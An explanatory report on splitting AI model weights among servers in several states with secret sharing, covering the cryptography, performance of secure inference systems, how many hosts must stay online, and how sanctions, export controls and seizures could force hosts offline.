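# Availability, sanctions and wartime seizure when model weights are split among servers in several states

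## Splitting model weights among servers in several states

A trained AI model of the kind behind chat assistants is a very long list of numbers, called weights, that determine how it responds. Running the model (inference) consists mostly of multiplying the weights by numbers that encode the user's text and adding up the results. Anyone who has the full list and the program that applies it can run the model, alter it or pass it on. Secret sharing, a cryptographic technique, divides the list into shares so that enough of them together can restore the weights but a few reveal nothing about them. Servers that hold one share each can also run the model jointly without putting the weights back together, a method called secret-shared inference. If the servers are in different states, no single government has the model on its territory.

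Each share has a host, meaning the operator and the server that hold it. The host state is the state where that server is located, and the home state is the state whose law governs the company that owns the model. No developer is known to serve a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, with its weights split among servers in several states, though researchers have run the cryptography on small language models. How governments would treat the hosts has to be inferred by analogy with other cloud services and seizures.

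An owner may use machines it does not control because it needs more computing capacity than it has at home, or because its customers insist on servers nearby. On an ordinary server, however, the weights are readable in memory while the model runs. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) lists cloud providers, cluster administrators and other customers of the same machines among those who can extract information about a model. If the server is abroad, the host state can do so too, by ordering an administrator to copy the weights or sending officers to seize the hardware.

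Most of the research aimed to protect the user who sends a private question to a model in the cloud, rather than the model's weights. Ma, Li and Schmid (2026) point out in *FuseFSS* that in many applications the model is public and only the input is secret. The same family of protocols can hide both, but a speed measured with public weights is weak evidence of the speed with hidden weights.

### Additive, Shamir and replicated sharing

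Secret sharing uses whole numbers and modular arithmetic, in which counting returns to zero after a fixed limit. For example, a weight of 0.07 can be written as 7 hundredths and represented by the number 7 modulo 11, where 0 follows 10. Working systems use a far larger limit.

In additive sharing, the owner draws all shares but one at random and chooses the last so that the shares sum to the weight. To split a weight of 7 among three hosts, working modulo 11, the owner might draw 4 and 9 and must then choose 5, because 4 + 9 + 5 = 18, which is 7 modulo 11. Two hosts that pool 4 and 9 learn nothing about the weight, because the missing share could be any number from 0 to 10, and each would give a different weight. The privacy threshold t, the largest number of shares that together reveal nothing about the weights, is therefore n − 1 for n hosts. But recovery takes all n shares, so the loss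 of a single disk makes the other shares useless unless the owner has kept a copy.

Adi Shamir's scheme of 1979 tolerates missing shares. The owner makes the secret the constant term of a polynomial of degree t, draws the other coefficients at random, and gives each host the polynomial's value at a different point. Any t + 1 shares then recover the secret, as Jandali, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Primitives to Support LLM-Scale Applications*, set out. With three hosts and t = 1 the polynomial is a straight line. Suppose the owner draws the slope 3:

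P(x) = 7 + 3x (modulo 11)

Host 1 receives P(1) = 10, host 2 receives P(2) = 13, which is 2 modulo 11, and host 3 receives P(3) = 16, which is 5. Any two hosts can find the line from their values. For example, hosts 1 and 2 subtract their values to get the slope, 2 − 10 = −8, which is 3 modulo 11. They then subtract the slope from host 1's value to get the weight, 10 − 3 = 7.

If a state takes only the first host's share, the number 10, it learns only that the weight plus the slope equals 10. A weight of 0 fits if the slope was 10, a weight of 1 fits if the slope was 9, and so on up to a weight of 10 with a slope of 0. Each of the eleven possible weights matches exactly one slope, and the owner drew the slope from all eleven with equal probability, so every weight remains as likely as it was before. More computing power does not help, because there is no key to guess. Zhang, Zheng and Lou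 (2026) call this property information-theoretic security in *SecureRouter*. The argument also holds for billions of weights, provided that the owner draws a fresh slope for each one. If two weights had the same slope, one host could subtract its two shares and learn the difference between the weights.

Replicated sharing gives each host several of the additive pieces. With the pieces 4, 9 and 5, host 1 holds 4 and 9, host 2 holds 9 and 5, and host 3 holds 5 and 4. *PraxiMLP* (2025) describes this layout as a 2-of-3 threshold, since any two hosts have all the pieces between them, while each host alone lacks one. Each host stores two pieces, twice as much as under Shamir's method. Storage grows steeply for larger groups. The general scheme makes one piece for every set of t hosts and gives it to every host outside that set, so seven hosts with t = 3 need 35 pieces per weight, of which each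 host stores 20. Replicated sharing is therefore suitable for groups of three or four, but Shamir's method is better for larger ones.

### How servers compute on shares

The user's device splits the encoded question in the same way and sends one share to each host. The hosts then run the model layer by layer, keeping every intermediate result in shares, and the user recombines the shares of the answer.

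Additions are simple. If each host adds its share of x to its share of y, the results are shares of x + y, and no host has sent a message. Multiplying a secret by a publicly known number is equally local. Multiplying two secrets, such as a hidden weight and a hidden input, takes communication. The standard method uses a prepared set of three random numbers a, b and c, with c = a × b, which the hosts also hold only as shares. To multiply w by x they reveal to one another the masked differences d = w − a and e = x − b, which are harmless because a and b are random and secret. Then

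w × x = c + d × b + e × a + d × e

and each host can compute its share of the right-hand side alone. With w = 7, x = 3, a = 2, b = 5 and c = 10, the differences are 5 and 9 (that is, −2), and the sum is 10 + 25 + 18 + 45 = 98. Modulo 11 that is 10, and so is 7 × 3 = 21. With Shamir shares, multiplication may also require more hosts than recovery does.

*Comet* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) assumes that a trusted third party generates all the random material, including these triples, but notes that servers can also produce triples among themselves by slower cryptographic methods. A third-party supplier knows a, every host sees d, and a + d is the weight. An authority that obtained the supplier's records and one host's message log could therefore compute the weights, whatever the nominal privacy threshold. An owner who relies on such a supplier must keep it out of the host states' reach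 too.

A language model also needs steps that are neither additions nor multiplications, such as comparing two numbers or taking an exponential. Protocols approximate these with polynomials or replace them with logic operations, and both methods require the servers to exchange a lot of data. When Yan and colleagues ran two models of about 7 billion weights under existing protocols, the servers spent over 90 per cent of the time on communication.

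Secret sharing hides the values of the weights but not the model's architecture, which the hosts must know to run the model. *Comet* also lets them learn what proportion of internal values is zero, which it uses to skip computation.

### Splitting the weights or splitting a key

An owner can apply the same mathematics to far less data by encrypting the weights, storing the encrypted file anywhere, and splitting only the decryption key. A key is a few dozen bytes long, and hosts need to combine their shares only when someone loads the model. One proposal for an international AI project would similarly protect stored weights by dividing the encrypted weights among the project's founding states.

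Key splitting protects a model's weights in storage but not in use. Once enough key holders have agreed, the machine that runs the model has all the weights unencrypted, and whoever controls that machine can copy them. The machine also keeps running if every key holder then disappears, at least until it has to restart. Secret-shared inference protects the weights during use because no machine ever holds them, but the hosts must stay connected for every word of every answer.

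### Why the hosts stand in different states

Splitting a model among three data centres in one country protects it from a dishonest administrator or a burglar, but does little against the country's own courts, which can send the same order to all three. If the data centres are in three different states and any two shares restore the weights, one state's officers can enter only one building. They obtain a file of random numbers and need a second government's help to restore the weights.

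European data-protection regulators apply this reasoning to personal data. *Recommendations 01/2020 on measures that supplement transfer tools* (final version, 2021), from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data-protection authorities, explain how companies may send personal data to countries whose authorities have excessive powers of access. In Use Case 5, "split or multi-party processing", a company splits its data so that no part suffices to reconstruct any of it, sends each part to an independent processor in a different jurisdiction, and merges the results itself. The EDPB accepts this as an effective safeguard under several conditions. If the processors compute jointly, none may learn anything new from doing so, and the algorithm must be secure against active adversaries, meaning participants who break the protocol's rules. The company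 must also have analysed what the authorities already know and could combine with a captured part.

The remaining condition is political. There must be "no evidence of collaboration between the public authorities" of the countries concerned that would give them access to all the parts, and neither country's authorities may have the legal power to reach every processor. Knowing where the data centres are is not enough to establish this, because if one cloud company owns three servers in three countries, the state where it has its headquarters may have legal power over all of them. Yan and colleagues note that system builders usually look for independent servers on different cloud platforms. This separates the companies but may leave them all under one state's law. In *Good-Enough LLM Obfuscation (GELO)*, Belikov and Fedotov (2026) consider it difficult in many practical deployments to satisfy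 the assumption that operators are independent and do not collude.

Use Case 5 can be applied to model weights with some care. The EDPB wrote it for personal data and assumed that an authority would need all the parts, as in additive sharing. Under a 2-of-3 scheme, any two of the three states could reconstruct the weights by collaborating. None of the conditions in Use Case 5 covers the opposite danger, that a processor stops and the computation fails. Such a failure is a nuisance for an exporter of personal data, but for the owner of a model that customers query every minute, it may be a greater risk than disclosure of the weights.

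The requirement of security against active adversaries also excludes much of the fastest work. *Comet*, *FuseFSS* and *SecureRouter* all assume servers that follow the protocol but try to learn what they can from the messages they see. A state that takes over a host and keeps it running could make it break the protocol. *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (2026) describes a system that meets the stronger standard by attaching authentication tags to the shared values. When a share was deliberately altered in a test, the computation stopped within a millisecond. This property, called security with abort, keeps the secrets safe but lets one misbehaving host halt the service. The paper demonstrates the system on BERT-Base, a 2018 language model with about 110 million parameters.

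### What secret-shared inference can do in 2025 and 2026

*From Models to Services* (2026), a review of security measures for hosted models, reports that a system called PUMA was the first to be tested on a model with 7 billion parameters. It took three servers about five minutes per token (a word or part of a word). Most other evaluations, according to the review, use models no larger than BERT. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) reports that BumbleBee, a two-party system that runs on ordinary processors, takes about eight minutes per token.

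| System | Model | Servers | Conditions | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUMA | 7 billion parameters | 3 | servers follow the protocol | about 5 minutes per token |
| BumbleBee | LLaMA-7B | 2 | no graphics processors | about 8 minutes per token |
| Comet | Llama2-7B | at least 2 | 512-token question, 5 Gbit/s link | 7.0 minutes for the first token |
| Comet | Llama2-7B | at least 2 | 512-token question, 100 Mbit/s link | 194.8 minutes for the first token |
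| FuseFSS | LLaMA-3.1-8B | 2 | 64-token input, one graphics processor per server | 10.6 seconds per pass, after preparation |

The two *Comet* rows matter most for hosts in different states, because they differ only in the connection. A fifty-fold cut in bandwidth made the first token almost thirty times slower. On the same slow link, PUMA took 722.7 minutes, about twelve hours. Later tokens come faster than the first, since the servers have already processed the question. On the fast link, *Comet* produced sixteen tokens in about 24 minutes, while the servers exchanged 659 gigabytes. At that average rate, about a minute and a half per token, a paragraph of 200 tokens would take roughly five hours.

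*FuseFSS* appears to cut running time from minutes to seconds, and part of that gain is real. The system runs on recent graphics processors and moves most of the heavy cryptography into a preparation phase, but that phase requires a lot of data. One pass over 64 tokens with LLaMA-7B uses up 134 gigabytes of random material that the servers can never use again, and sending it over a single 5 Gbit/s line would take about three and a half minutes. The experiments also treat the weights as public unless stated otherwise, although Ma and colleagues say that their method works with hidden weights as well. Distance slows the system further. It ran BERT-Base in 1.15 seconds on the test machines, but Ma and colleagues project 9.94 seconds for servers on a wide-area network with a round trip of 4 milliseconds. A round trip between continents takes many times longer than 4 milliseconds.

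*High-Throughput and Scalable Secure Inference Protocols for Deep Learning* (2026) reports experiments with 11, 21, 31 and 63 parties, run on 11 rented cloud servers with a simulated round-trip time of 40 milliseconds. The PUMA, BumbleBee and FuseFSS results for models with 7 and 8 billion parameters come from only two or three servers, which is very few for a scheme meant to survive a war or a sanctions campaign.

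These systems are very far from being able to serve a frontier model. Developers rarely publish the size of their strongest models, but the largest openly available ones have around a trillion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as the models in these tests. If the time grew only in proportion to size, a model of 700 billion parameters would need about twelve hours to produce its first token under *Comet* on the fast link. A commercial chat service produces tens of tokens per second. Belikov and Fedotov put the slowdown at one to two orders of magnitude, which fits the online phase of *FuseFSS*, but the systems that take minutes per token are closer to four orders of magnitude slower. For now, secret-shared inference with a frontier model remains theoretical, though it may be plausible for a much smaller model whose users can wait for answers.

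The practical alternative is trusted hardware, a processor that keeps the model encrypted in memory and shuts out the machine's own administrator. *Trusted Model Environment* cites benchmarks in which it adds less than 7 per cent to the running time, and *Confidential LLM Inference* calls it the only pragmatic protection at present. It gives a weaker guarantee against seizure than secret sharing does, because the machine contains the complete model, whereas a host with a single secret share has nothing comparable to extract. A state that seizes the machine can extract the model if its engineers can defeat the chip. Belikov and Fedotov, whose own design relies on such hardware, exclude physical attacks from the threats they consider.

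### Loss and capture

A host state can harm the owner in two ways. It can cause a loss, in which a host stops taking part, or a capture, in which the state or another outsider obtains a host's share. Either can happen without the other, or both can happen together.

Lost and captured hosts count against different limits. If a task needs at least k of the n hosts online (the operating quorum), the service survives n − k losses. The weights stay secret as long as no single party obtains more than t shares (the privacy threshold). In the 2-of-3 example, the weights can still be recovered after one loss and stay secret after one capture. The owner notices a loss at once because the host stops responding, but a capture may leave no trace. If officials copy a disk overnight and leave the server running, they gain a share without interrupting the service.

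| | Nobody obtains the share | An outsider obtains the share |
|---|---|---|
| **The host keeps running** | Neither: normal operation | Capture only: officials copy the disk and leave the server in place |
| **The host stops taking part** | Loss only: a cut cable isolates the data centre | Loss and capture: the state confiscates the server |

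## How many servers must stay online for inference to continue

How many servers a split model can lose depends on what the remaining servers must do. Reassembling the stored weights takes the fewest servers. Running the model while the weights stay split usually takes more, because the servers have to multiply secret numbers together. Delivering a correct answer while some servers send false messages can take more still. A description such as "2-of-3" normally gives only the number of servers needed to recover the weights. A 2-of-3 service may therefore stop when one server goes offline, even though the owner can still restore the weights from the other two.

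### Why multiplication needs more hosts than recovery

With Shamir shares and a privacy threshold of t, any t + 1 hosts can recover the weights, because t + 1 points fix a polynomial of degree t. The same number is enough after additions, since the sum of two polynomials of degree t has degree at most t. But if each host multiplies its share of a weight by its share of the input, the results lie on the product of the two polynomials, which has degree 2t, so fixing it takes points from 2t + 1 hosts.

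The weight 7 from the earlier example lies on the line P(x) = 7 + 3x, modulo 11, and the three hosts hold 10, 2 and 5. Suppose the user's device splits the input 3 with the line Q(x) = 3 + 4x, so that the hosts receive 7, 0 and 4. Their products are 70, 0 and 20, or 4, 0 and 9 modulo 11, and these lie on a parabola:

P(x) × Q(x) = 10 + 4x + x² (modulo 11)

The constant term is the correct product, because 7 × 3 = 21, which is 10 modulo 11. Three hosts can find it by taking three times the first value, minus three times the second, plus the third, which gives 12 − 0 + 9 = 21. If host 3 is offline, the other two can still recover the weight, but they cannot multiply by it, because for every possible constant term there is a parabola through their two points.

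The hosts also have to bring the result back to a straight line, or the next multiplication would raise the degree again. Each host splits its product with a fresh random line and sends one piece to each of the others. Every host then multiplies the three pieces it holds by 3, −3 and 1, as before, and adds the results to get a new share of the product. *Trading Correctness for Privacy in Unconditional Multi-party Computation* (Fitzi, Hirt and Maurer) uses this technique and states that twice the degree, t, must be smaller than the number of hosts. The plain protocol therefore needs 2t + 1 hosts online in every layer of the model, for every token.

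| Hosts (n) | Privacy threshold (t) | Hosts needed to recover the weights | Losses survived | Hosts needed for plain inference | Losses survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 0 |
| 7 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| 7 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 7 | 0 |

An owner with five hosts who chooses t = 2 can lose two of them and still restore the model, but any one of the five host states can interrupt the service. Lowering t to 1 lets the service survive two outages, but then two governments with a share each can reconstruct the weights, instead of three. With seven hosts and t = 2, the service survives two outages and reconstructing the weights still takes three governments.

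### Continuing with t + 1 hosts

Hosts can avoid the larger quorum while a user is waiting by using Beaver triples, named after Donald Beaver. Each triple consists of secret random values a and b and their product c = a × b, all prepared in advance. To multiply w by x using Shamir shares, the hosts reveal the masked differences w − a and x − b. These lie on polynomials of degree t, so t + 1 hosts can reveal them. Each host then does the remaining steps alone, because the only multiplication of one secret by another was done when c was computed. With enough triples in stock, five hosts with t = 2 can lose two members and continue answering.

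The stock limits how long the hosts can do so. Each triple can be used for only one multiplication, because if the hosts masked two weights with the same a, anyone who saw the two masked values could subtract them and learn how far apart the weights are. With a separate triple for each weight, a model of 7 billion weights would need about 168 gigabytes of triples per host for every token, at 8 bytes per number. Hosts can avoid most of this by masking a whole weight matrix W once, with a random matrix A, and preparing only a random vector b and the product A × b for each token. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns then needs 8,192 fresh numbers per token, instead of about 50 million with separate triples. This does not help with multiplications in which both numbers depend on the user's text, and comparisons and exponentials need their own prepared material. The preparation can be large, as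 with the 134 gigabytes that *FuseFSS* used up on one short pass.

While at least 2t + 1 hosts are online, they can make the required triples among themselves using the plain protocol. If an outage leaves only t + 1, the remaining hosts need techniques developed for two parties who do not trust each other, such as homomorphic encryption or oblivious transfer. Homomorphic encryption allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers. In oblivious transfer, a sender offers two values and the receiver obtains one of them without revealing which.

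Both need more computation and traffic than the plain protocol, and they weaken the guarantee. Secrecy against half or more of the participants must depend on a mathematical problem that nobody can yet solve fast enough, as Acharya, Hazay and colleagues point out in *Best of Both Worlds*. A host state that records the encrypted traffic during an outage could decrypt it years later if the encryption fails. Using an outside supplier of triples avoids the heavy cryptography, but the supplier becomes another target for seizure.

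### When three servers become two

Replicated sharing among three hosts has the same gap between recovery and inference, and a simple way across it. As before, host 1 holds the pieces 4 and 9 of the weight 7, host 2 holds 9 and 5, and host 3 holds 5 and 4. Let the input 3 consist of the pieces 6, 2 and 6, laid out in the same way. Multiplying the two sums gives nine terms:

(4 + 9 + 5) × (6 + 2 + 6)

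When all three hosts are online, each computes three of the nine terms from pieces it has, and the hosts exchange masked results to restore the layout. If host 3 goes offline, hosts 1 and 2 can still compute seven terms. The other two, 4 × 6 and 5 × 6, combine a first piece with a third piece, and only host 3 held both.

The two surviving hosts can switch to a two-party sharing without exchanging messages. Host 1 adds its two pieces and gets 13, which is 2 modulo 11. Host 2 ignores its copy of the second piece and uses only the 5. The new shares, 2 and 5, add up to 7. The hosts convert the input in the same way, into 8 and 6, and then run a two-party protocol that obtains the missing products with a triple or with oblivious transfer. Intermediate results have the same layout, so an interrupted query need not restart. Triples prepared in replicated form can also be converted, so the same stock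 can be used by any surviving pair.

After the outage, host 1 still does not know the 5 and host 2 still does not know the 4, so a government that captures one of the two hosts learns no more than it would have before. But losing another host would end the service, and if one of the two cheats, there is no longer a majority to outvote it.

The timings for PUMA (three servers) and BumbleBee (two) are a poor estimate of how much speed a host would lose by switching from one to the other, because they come from different machines and a fixed set of servers. To switch during service, a host would also need to have both protocols installed and tested in advance.

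### Why additive schemes stop at the first loss

This conversion is impossible when each of n hosts holds a single additive piece, because no other host has a copy of a missing piece. Triples do not help either, since revealing w − a requires a piece from every host.

Ishai, Kushilevitz and colleagues explain in *On Combining Privacy with Guaranteed Output Delivery in Secure Multiparty Computation* why no protocol can avoid this. If an attacker who controls n − 1 hosts must learn nothing, then those same hosts cannot recover the secret when they are honest, because they hold the same shares in both cases. This limit applies to every two-server system that hides the weights by additive sharing. Either host state can stop inference by switching off its server, and only an owner with a copy of the weights can start it again.

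### False messages

A host that sends wrong numbers does more damage than a silent one, because the others must first find out which numbers are wrong. Suppose three hosts hold the shares 10, 2 and 5 of the weight 7, but the third reports 6. Hosts 1 and 2 together give the weight 7, hosts 1 and 3 give 1, and hosts 2 and 3 give 5. These results don't show which pair is right. A fourth host with the share 8 makes it possible to identify the false share, because three of the four points then lie on one line and no other line passes through more than two. In general, correcting e false shares takes t + 1 + 2e shares in all, or 3t + 1 if all t captured hosts may send false shares.

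Authentication tags reduce the number of hosts needed. If every share carries a tag that its host cannot forge, the other hosts can treat a false share as missing, with a tiny probability of error. Protocols of this kind need 2t + 1 hosts to tolerate t hostile ones, and a broadcast channel, which ensures that every host receives the same version of a message. Three states can then tolerate one hostile government if the other two hosts follow the protocol.

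Such protocols offer guaranteed output delivery, which means that misbehaving or absent hosts cannot prevent a result as long as there are no more of them than the stated number. For secret-shared inference, this differs from security with abort almost entirely in availability. Cryptographers also worry that a cheating party may learn the result first and withhold it from everyone else, but this matters less here because the hosts send their shares of the answer to the user and need not see it themselves.

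Richard Cleve proved in 1986 that no protocol can guarantee output for every function if half or more of the participants may be corrupt. Bhadauria, Chiang and colleagues give a short argument about protocols that end with a joint decryption in *Minimizing the Use of the Honest Majority in YOSO MPC*. If decryption must work when t of the n key holders do not take part, the other n − t must be able to decrypt alone. When t is more than half of n, n − t is smaller than t, so a group of t could also decrypt, and the secret is not safe from them.

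The same paper describes a protocol in which little of the work requires an honest majority. A series of committees carries out the main computation on encrypted data, and each committee needs only one honest member. Only the committee that decrypts the result needs an honest majority, and its work does not grow with the size of the computation. An owner could in principle place the heavy computing in states it trusts little and the decryption in states it trusts more. However, the protocol also relies on a public bulletin board, which requires an honest majority if the participants build it over ordinary connections.

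### Weights that persist between queries

Security with abort can protect secrets against n − 1 hosts, and guaranteed output delivery can be achieved despite any misbehaving minority. An owner would like one protocol with both properties. Ishai and colleagues found in 2006 that whether this is possible depends on whether the hosts must store a secret between computations.

For a one-off task, participants can partly combine guaranteed output with privacy against a majority. They first run a protocol that is private against up to n − 1 of the n participants. It produces shares from which an honest majority can reconstruct the result, even if the others send false shares. If somebody aborts this phase, the participants start again with an ordinary honest-majority protocol and their original inputs. The combined protocol guarantees output against any misbehaving minority and keeps the inputs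 private from any number of participants who follow the rules but pool what they see. It does not keep the inputs private from a majority that breaks the rules, because that majority can force the second phase and read everything in it.

For that harder case, the 2006 paper ruled out protocols with a fixed number of communication rounds but left open whether longer ones could work. *On Achieving the "Best of Both Worlds" in Secure Multiparty Computation* (Ishai, Katz and colleagues, 2010) reported that, for functions in general, a single protocol cannot give the best possible security in both settings.

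A stricter limit applies to model weights because they stay with the hosts between queries, which makes inference a reactive, or stateful, task. Ishai and colleagues prove that no protocol for reactive tasks in general can both guarantee an output when s hosts fail and preserve privacy against t hosts if s + t ≥ n. This limit holds even if the s failing hosts only stop responding and the t curious hosts follow every instruction. It also holds for attackers with limited computing power, so stronger encryption cannot overcome it.

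If a model is split among n hosts and any s of them may leave, the remaining n − s must be able to run it. If any t colluding hosts are supposed to learn nothing, n − s must be larger than t. Otherwise, those t hosts could pretend that the others had disconnected and run the model themselves. With five host states, an owner who wants secrecy against any four must accept that each state can halt the service. The service can survive the loss of one state if the owner settles for secrecy against any three, and the loss of two if the owner settles for secrecy against any two.

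An additive scheme still fails when a host is absent, even if each query is treated as a separate one-off task. The hosts would enter their shares as inputs, and the formal definition of guaranteed output replaces a missing input with a default value such as zero. If the pieces are 4, 9 and 5 and the host with the 5 is absent, the weight becomes 4 + 9 + 0 = 13, or 2 modulo 11, where it should be 7. The user receives an output on time, but from a model with the wrong weights. The owner could instead supply the weights afresh for every query, but would then have to stay online and send out shares of the entire model each time.

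Beerliová-Trubíniová, Fitzi and colleagues, in *MPC vs. SFE*, found another case in which memory makes the difference, this time for protocols that must never fail, even with a tiny probability. In a version with four host states, A, B, C and D, exactly one of three things may happen: A's government secretly reads its server, or D's server crashes while either B's or C's government takes over its own server. For a one-off computation, the hosts can trust D to do the work and give the result to A first. If D crashes, they know that nobody is reading A's server, so they send their inputs to A and let it finish.

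That solution is unavailable for a stored secret that A does not already know. If D is silent and B and C send contradictory messages, A cannot always tell which message is false.

### Outages and captures at the same time

A single threshold for "corrupt" hosts hides the difference between a loss and a capture. Fitzi and colleagues gave each kind of harm its own number in 1998. They write tₐ for hosts under an attacker's full control, tₚ for hosts whose data the attacker only reads, and t_f for hosts that crash without revealing anything. If the hosts have a broadcast channel and accept a negligible probability of failure, they can compute every function securely exactly when

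2tₐ + 2tₚ + t_f < n

Inference can continue while 2tₐ + 2tₚ + t_f < n, where n is the number of host states, tₐ the number running altered software, tₚ the number secretly copying their server's disk, and t_f the number whose servers have crashed. A capture therefore reduces the margin twice as much as an outage. If one of seven hosts alters its software and another copies its disk, the left-hand side is 4 + t_f, so the service can lose two more hosts. The formula agrees with the plain quorum above, since a privacy threshold of t = tₐ + tₚ requires at least 2t + 1 hosts to remain after the crashes. It applies to protocols that are secure against unlimited computing power and start without prepared material, so protocols that prepare Beaver triples in advance can need fewer hosts.

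Without a broadcast channel, the hosts must also satisfy 3tₐ + t_f < n. The seven hosts in the example still do, since 3 + 2 is less than 7.

For protocols with no probability of failure, the paper also required 3tₐ + tₚ + t_f < n, which was too weak. *An error in the mixed adversary protocol by Fitzi, Hirt and Maurer* (Damgard, 1999) showed that the protocol needs a stronger condition, and Beerliová-Trubíniová and colleagues give the bound as 3tₐ + 2tₚ + t_f < n. The correction matters for small groups. With five hosts, one hostile and one whose data is being read, the original conditions hold but the corrected one fails, because 3 + 2 is not less than 5.

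Some protocols treat a silent host the same as a captured one. Each host keeps its own share and a piece of every other host's share. When a host stops responding, the others rebuild its share, publish it among themselves, and do its part of every later multiplication. Fitzi and colleagues prove that this works against an attacker who both reads and stops up to t of the n hosts, as long as 2t < n. If the silent host was already captured, publishing its share gives the attacker no new information.

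After an ordinary outage, however, the published share may be one that the attacker did not have. For example, suppose a government has captured one of five hosts in a system with t = 2. A cable fault then isolates a second host, and a power cut disables a third. The other hosts rebuild and publish both missing shares. The government now has three shares, enough to reconstruct the whole model, although it captured only one host and the system was meant to withstand the capture of two.

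The 1998 protocol for mixed attacks avoids this by leaving out the shares of hosts that don't respond, up to the permitted number t_f. If more than t_f hosts drop out, it treats the excess as cheaters and shares all values again with a polynomial of lower degree. This is sound only if at most t_f honest hosts crash. Suppose seven hosts run the protocol with tₐ = 2 and t_f = 2, and three honest hosts lose power. The protocol counts one of them as a cheater and reduces the privacy threshold from 2 to 1. If two cooperating governments have captured two of the four remaining hosts, they can now recover the weights from those hosts' shares. An owner who values secrecy more than service should make the protocol stop instead of lowering the threshold.

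The table shows how many outages seven hosts can absorb, in addition to a given number of captures, under three rules.

| Captured hosts | Silent hosts left out, small error allowed | Silent hosts counted as captured, small error allowed | Captured hosts may lie, no error allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | not possible |

These figures assume a network on which every message arrives within a known time, so a missing message proves a fault. Between continents, a slow host can't be distinguished from a crashed one. In the model of Fitzi and colleagues, a crashed host never comes back, so a real service would need a separate procedure for readmitting or replacing it.

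### Fall-back secrecy for any coalition

Acharya and colleagues start from a problem that David Chaum posed in 1989. The spymasters of several countries want to find out which of their agents work for more than one of them, without showing each other their lists of agents. They fear that most of the countries might collude, or that a few might break the encryption. Fall-back security addresses both fears. The owner lists the coalitions that must learn nothing even with unlimited computing power, and any other coalition short of the full group would have to break the encryption to learn anything. Such protocols exist exactly when no two coalitions on the list together include every participant.

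With five host states A to E, an owner could list A, B and C as one possible coalition and C and D as another, since E belongs to neither. It could not list A, B and C as one coalition and D and E as another, because the two would include all five states.

Fall-back security keeps recorded traffic secret from the listed coalitions even if the encryption fails decades later, but it does not improve availability. Acharya and colleagues guarantee only security with abort against hosts that break the rules. Their construction for hosts that follow the rules splits each input among all n participants and needs every piece, so one state can halt it.

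A protocol by Lucas and colleagues, which Acharya and colleagues describe, lets the owner choose a balance between guaranteed output and secrecy. For n hosts and a chosen number ρ below n/2, it guarantees output if fewer than ρ hosts misbehave. It keeps secrets if fewer than n − ρ misbehave, though the computation may abort. With seven hosts, each in a different state, and ρ = 2, the service continues despite one hostile state, and the weights stay secret even if four states collude.

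### The claim that one honest server is enough

Shrestha, Ravichandran and Kim (2024), in *Secure Multiparty Generative AI*, claimed a better combination for a language model, in which one honest server keeps the system secure and a majority of servers is enough to run it. This is impossible for secret-shared weights. With five hosts, security with a single honest host requires t = 4 and operation with any three requires s = 2, so s + t would be six, but it must be less than five.

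The system divides the model by layer instead of using secret shares, so it does not contradict the theorem. A computer under the owner's control keeps the first and last parts of the model, and outside servers each hold some of the layers in between, complete and readable. In the test with Llama 3.1 8B, which has 8.03 billion weights, the middle layers were split into two blocks of 3.27 billion weights each. A state that seized a server holding one block would obtain about 41 per cent of the model, whereas a single Shamir share would reveal nothing about it.

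The promise that one honest server is enough to protect the weights also fails once the system has backup copies. Six servers hold the two blocks, three for each, so that the owner can compare their results. An attacker who captures one server from each group has both blocks, about 81 per cent of the weights, even though the other four servers are honest. The remaining weights are on the owner's own machine, and the honest outside servers do not protect them.

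The majority rule applies separately to each block. If two servers with the same block fail, four of the six are still running, but no other server can confirm the third one's result. The published pseudocode is stricter than the paper's claim, because it accepts a result only if the number of other servers with matching results is more than half the size of the group. With three copies, all three must agree, so one unresponsive server stops the computation. The paper's probabilities assume that two matching results are enough.

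The system offers weaker secrecy than secret-shared inference but is much faster. Shrestha and colleagues measured 1.15 tokens per second with two blocks and a 50-token answer, compared with 38 tokens per second on a single machine.

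## Sanctions and export controls that force a host to stop

A government can force a host to leave the group, even when its machines and connection work well, by forbidding someone to deal with it. The ban may come from the home state, the state of another host, or the state where the host's cloud supplier has its headquarters. In each case the group loses the use of the host's share of the weights, but nobody seizes the share, which stays on the host's disk.

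### Who may not deal with whom

Under asset-blocking sanctions, a government lists a person or company and forbids everyone under its jurisdiction to handle the listed party's property or to supply it with money, goods or services. In the United States, the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) keeps the list and applies the same bans to dealings with companies in which listed parties own half or more. The bans bind US citizens and permanent residents everywhere, companies formed under US law and anyone in the United States. If OFAC lists a host, a model's American owner has to stop paying it and sending it software, so the host drops out. If OFAC lists the owner, every host under US jurisdiction has to stop running its part of the model. Hosts elsewhere may in principle continue, but many would probably leave too, because OFAC can also list foreigners who give a listed party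 material support.

A ban on services applies to a country and a type of work, so the government does not have to list particular people or companies. In 2022 the EU forbade its companies to provide IT consultancy to the Russian government or to companies established in Russia. In 2024 the US Treasury forbade Americans to provide anyone in Russia with IT support or cloud services for business-management software. A host in the target country may lose the foreign firms that maintain its machines or rent them to it. Hosts in other countries keep running but may have to refuse customers in the target country.

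Export licensing requires an exporter to get permission before sending controlled goods, software or technology to certain countries or recipients. US rules still apply once the item is abroad, so a foreign company may need permission to pass it on. Under a new licensing rule of the usual kind, a host that already has its share can keep running, but the owner cannot send a new version of the weights, a replacement graphics processor, or a share for a substitute host. The existing host drops out later, when a part fails or the other hosts move to a newer model.

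A state may respond to foreign sanctions with countersanctions that forbid its companies to do business with the foreign owner, which forces a host there to stop. Countersanctions may instead require the host to stay online by forbidding companies to obey the foreign sanctions. The EU's blocking statute of 1996 forbids EU companies to comply with certain US measures against Cuba and Iran. After the United States listed Bank Melli Iran in 2018, Telekom Deutschland cancelled the phone and internet contracts of the bank's German branch. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2021 that the bank could invoke the statute in a civil court. If the evidence suggested that Telekom had acted to comply with US sanctions, Telekom would have to prove that it had another reason. The court also told the German judges to weigh the losses Telekom might suffer if it had to keep the customer. China's Anti-Foreign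 Sanctions Law of 2021 similarly forbids companies to help carry out discriminatory foreign measures against Chinese citizens and organisations, and lets the victims sue.

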